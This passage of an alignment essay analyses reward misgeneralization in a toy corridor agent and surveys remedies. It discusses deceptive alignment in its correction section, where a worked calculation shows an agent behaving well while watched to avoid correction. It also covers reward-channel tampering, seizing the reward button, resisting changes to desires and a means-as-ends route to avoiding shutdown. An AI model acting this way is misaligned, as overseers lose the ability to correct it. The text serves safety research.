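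The argument that reality corrects predictions but not motivations also needs qualifying here. If the corridor agent keeps learning, reality corrects r̂ much as it corrects the transition model, though rewards may carry less information than images because each one is a single number. Rewards can't correct a difference between R and what the designers wanted, but the corridor has no such difference because R is exactly right. The argument is worrying when it concerns human values for which nobody has a reliable R, and we can learn little about that case from an agent that fails under a perfect R.

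Critics of the claim reply that training on human preferences also penalizes bad motivations. They add that alignment may need only a pointer to knowledge the AI already has. For example, training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost only thousands. The corridor also fits this argument, because rewarding the agent once for touching a coin away from the wall would redirect everything it knows about moving.

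A fairer experiment would train the reward predictor and the transition model on data with matching gaps and compare their errors in the test. If the reward predictor consistently did worse, we would learn something about reward prediction, whether we call its errors false beliefs or misgeneralized goals.

### Which remedies fit

The two readings describe the same repairs in different words:

| Remedy | On the belief reading | On the goal reading | What decides whether it works |
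|---|---|---|---|
| more varied rewards | supplies missing evidence | trains a different goal | whether some episodes separate the coin from the wall |
| uncertainty estimates | show what the agent doesn't know | show which goals training left open | whether disagreement changes what the agent does |
| continued learning | corrects the belief | replaces the goal | whether the agent meets its error while it can still recover |
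| outside correction | tells the agent the truth | edits the goal | whether the agent interferes |

Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of training tasks to remove many accidental correlations between reward and other features. Some correlations would probably remain because they hold in almost every task. Many real tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the acquisition of resources for its own sake. Moving a coin away from a wall is easy, but designing a broad set of useful tasks in which money and tools don't help is much harder.

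More reward data also won't help if the rewards are consistently wrong. If supervisors reward answers based on their own false beliefs, they may teach a system to be convincing instead of truthful. A perfectly accurate r̂ would then predict their approval, and a planner that used it would choose answers that convince them.

The story of King Midas illustrates the case for uncertainty estimates. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and lost his food and his daughter. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that the story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what Midas wanted and had asked whether he meant food too. He recommends that agents keep learning about reward as they act, especially when their uncertainty creates a large risk, but says the field still needs methods that do this at scale.

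The corridor shows why the genie has to ask rather than just hesitate. The two candidate predictors, with weights (10, 0) and (0, 10), differ as much about the coin as about the wall, so a rule that stops the agent wherever they differ would keep it away from both. The agent still needs a person, a sign or an experiment to find out which predictor is right.

Continued learning looks like the natural cure for a false belief. Its limits are a theme of Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which responds to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. An agent that never stops learning doesn't spend much time in unfamiliar situations, because acting in them makes them familiar. In his replies to readers, Byrnes names two exceptions:

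- Some actions are irreversible. If an agent's plan is to copy itself to another computer or to rewrite its reward function, an update afterwards comes too late.
- An agent may deliberately avoid some experiences. Many people never try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would give them a strong reward and change what they want, but they never take it, so the change never happens.

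The learning corridor agent normally wastes one episode because its weights are wrong. If touching the wall sealed the passage for good, the update would still correct r̂, but the agent could no longer reach a coin.

An agent can also miss evidence without any foresight. Suppose that touching the wall really does give a reward of 3, and that an agent learning only from its latest episodes predicts 3 for the wall and 2 for the coin. It scores the wall at 2.21 and the coin at 1.71, so it goes to the wall. It receives the reward it predicted and observes no error to correct, even though the coin would have given it 10. An agent tends to correct predictions that are too high, because they lead it to the place where it can test them, while predictions that are too low keep it away. Occasional random actions would eventually take this agent to the coin, but they are less reliable against an agent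 that knows what it is avoiding and why.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that learning for longer can also do harm. Byrnes separates learning that changes what an agent expects from learning that changes what it desires. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only expectations, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire to do it again. The longer an agent's desires adapt to its reward function, the better they fit the function's mistakes. For example, if human feedback counts towards the reward, the agent may come to favour forcing people to give good feedback. Byrnes offers no neat solution. Stopping the process early limits this problem, but it leaves the agent with whatever desires happened to form first, and those may extend badly to concepts it acquires later.

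This division puts r̂ with the desires, because rewards train it. A defender of the belief reading would count it among the expectations. Under either label, more learning helps when R is right, as in the corridor. But if R is flawed, an accurate r̂ leads the agent to exploit the flaw, so the defender would be wrong to conclude that updating r̂ is always good.

The most direct way to repair the corridor agent is to set its weights to 10 and 0 by hand. Byrnes once proposed a similar approach for advanced agents, finding the internal concept that stands for human flourishing, turning it into a very strong desire and limiting later updates, but he has since become more pessimistic about it. We know what each of the corridor agent's weights stands for and what the right values are, but in a large network someone would first have to find the concept and then make sure its meaning didn't change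 as the agent learned more.

### How the agent responds to correction

As the correction test showed, an agent that is unsure what gives reward has a reason to seek out evidence. An agent that foresees the effect of retraining may instead protect its present objective. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a man in the middle of a long nuclear disarmament project refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because the project would fail if he stopped caring about it. Byrnes expects that advanced agents will, by default, resist changes to their desires for the same reason. But other desires might lead an agent to accept or even welcome such changes, as people often welcome the way their own desires change over the decades.

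Resistance can look like good behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which an agent strategically earns high reward in training because this makes supervisors more willing to deploy it and gradient descent less likely to change its goals.

Suppose that the corridor agent with weights of 2 and 8 knows that its designers will watch one episode, and that they will correct its weights if it goes to the wall. After that come k episodes that nobody watches. Judged by its present r̂, the two strategies are worth

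wall now, corrected afterwards: 5.88 + 1.71k

coin now, wall afterwards: 1.71 + 5.88k.

Going to the coin now is better when k is greater than 1. The designers would see a faultless run and would not change the weights.

To do this, the agent has to know when its designers are watching, foresee the update and take later episodes into account, which PlaNet can't do. An agent that wanted reward would reach the same decision if it were certain that walls gave reward. The danger therefore comes from these abilities combined with a reward estimate that evidence can't change, and a safety evaluation could look for each separately.

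An agent that wants the reward signal itself is a different problem, because better rewards don't solve it. Ngo and colleagues point out that tampering with the reward mechanism can earn high reward under any reward function, even a perfect one. Training could therefore reinforce an interest in the mechanism, and on the belief reading this seems bound to happen eventually.

By contrast, Byrnes expects that an agent will by default want whatever led to the reward, not the reward signal itself, like the child in his example who wants candy and not brain signals. If people reward an agent by pressing a red button, it will probably want someone to press the button, and may try to seize it. But it needn't want to short-circuit the wire behind the button, even if it knows exactly how the wiring works, because by its present values that would ruin the best thing in the world. He stresses that this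 preference "isn't a false belief". If the agent did short the wire once, however, the resulting reward would update its estimate of that action's value, and it would want to do it again.

A reader objected that this is a delicate balance, because a slightly smarter agent might care about the wire instead of the button. Byrnes agreed that he had no plan for a reward function that would make a superintelligent agent safe.

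Here the readings predict different behaviour, so the question is substantive. An experimenter can investigate it in a planning agent by evaluating r̂ on states where the reward channel reads 10 but there is no coin or wall. If r̂ is high there, the planner has a reason to tamper with the channel as soon as it finds a way. If r̂ is low, the agent will probably leave the channel alone until it discovers by accident what the channel can do.

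For now, designers usually correct an agent by watching what it does, switching it off if they don't like the result, and changing the training. Byrnes expects this to work until agents plan well enough to work around the designers' intervention, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch. His argument doesn't depend on a verdict about the agent's goal, because he says the result is the same whether an agent is ruthless because it is thinking about its reward signal or because ruthlessness seems right to it.

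### How much harm the error does

The frozen corridor agent loses 8.57 per episode whether we call its error a false belief or a misgeneralized goal. The harm from such an error depends on the environment, and even a small error can produce the worst possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this for reward functions that give some credit to what is only a step toward a goal. Their r̂ is a stand-in for what a person wants, often learned from the person's choices, so it is closer to a chatbot's reward model than to PlaNet's predictor. But their result concerns an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong reward function, as PlaNet's planner does when its r̂ is slightly wrong.

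Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The best policy always moves, and its average reward per step is

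ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97. Suppose r̂ is right about the common state and the terminal goal but gives 5 instead of −1 for the instrumental goal. Under r̂, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while the policy that is best under the true reward earns only about 1.03, because it spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Any r̂ above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal has this effect, and 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

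Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how far r̂ has moved from the true reward r towards the value function V, which also counts the rewards still to come. Apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where β runs from just above 0 to 1. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal comes next. With the numbers above, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the agent there. The general theorem states that for any fixed minimum β, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst possible average.

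This is possible because, in this environment, the agent can't return often to the high-reward states but can return often to states that have a high value and a reward well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur more widely, but they say their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real systems.

The corridor can have the same problem. Suppose that r̂ is 10 at the coin, as it should be, but also gives a small reward w for each step that the agent spends on the square beside it. Touching the coin still ends the episode. Once the agent is on that square, touching the coin at the next step is worth 0.95 · 10 = 9.5. Waiting there forever is worth

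w · (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 19w.

If w is more than 0.5, an agent that looks far enough ahead never touches the coin, even though it has learned the coin's reward correctly and is right beside it. A mistake one-twentieth the size of that reward is enough to stop it.

Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that it stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because the learned function rewarded progress and the agent could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas it could finish the level only once. Learning from the game's own score could have moved the agent, but continued learning from this function wouldn't have, because every further step there confirmed the agent's prediction.

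The consequences could be more serious outside games. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose treatment involves resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist's reward function gives credit for each short period of resistance, and a cured patient leaves, the therapist may keep asking for short periods and never cure anyone. They also describe an unusual way an agent might avoid being switched off. People want it to shut down, so its learned reward function gives some credit for steps towards shutting down, and the agent can get more reward by staying on and taking such steps forever. It doesn't need to value its own survival or protect its objective, so a test for only those motives could miss the problem.

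The error can come from the way people make choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste or may want to be healthy. Standard methods assume that people compare short stretches of behaviour only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method with unlimited data learns the value function, up to a constant, as if it were the reward, when people compare single steps this way and the comparisons link all the states.

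One remedy is to model those choices better. Van Roy describes a method that scores each stretch of behaviour by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it ends, and learns the two separately. A planner could then use the reward part without counting anticipated rewards as if they had already arrived. The separation would have to be very good, though, since in the three-state example even 2% of the value function left in the reward was too much.
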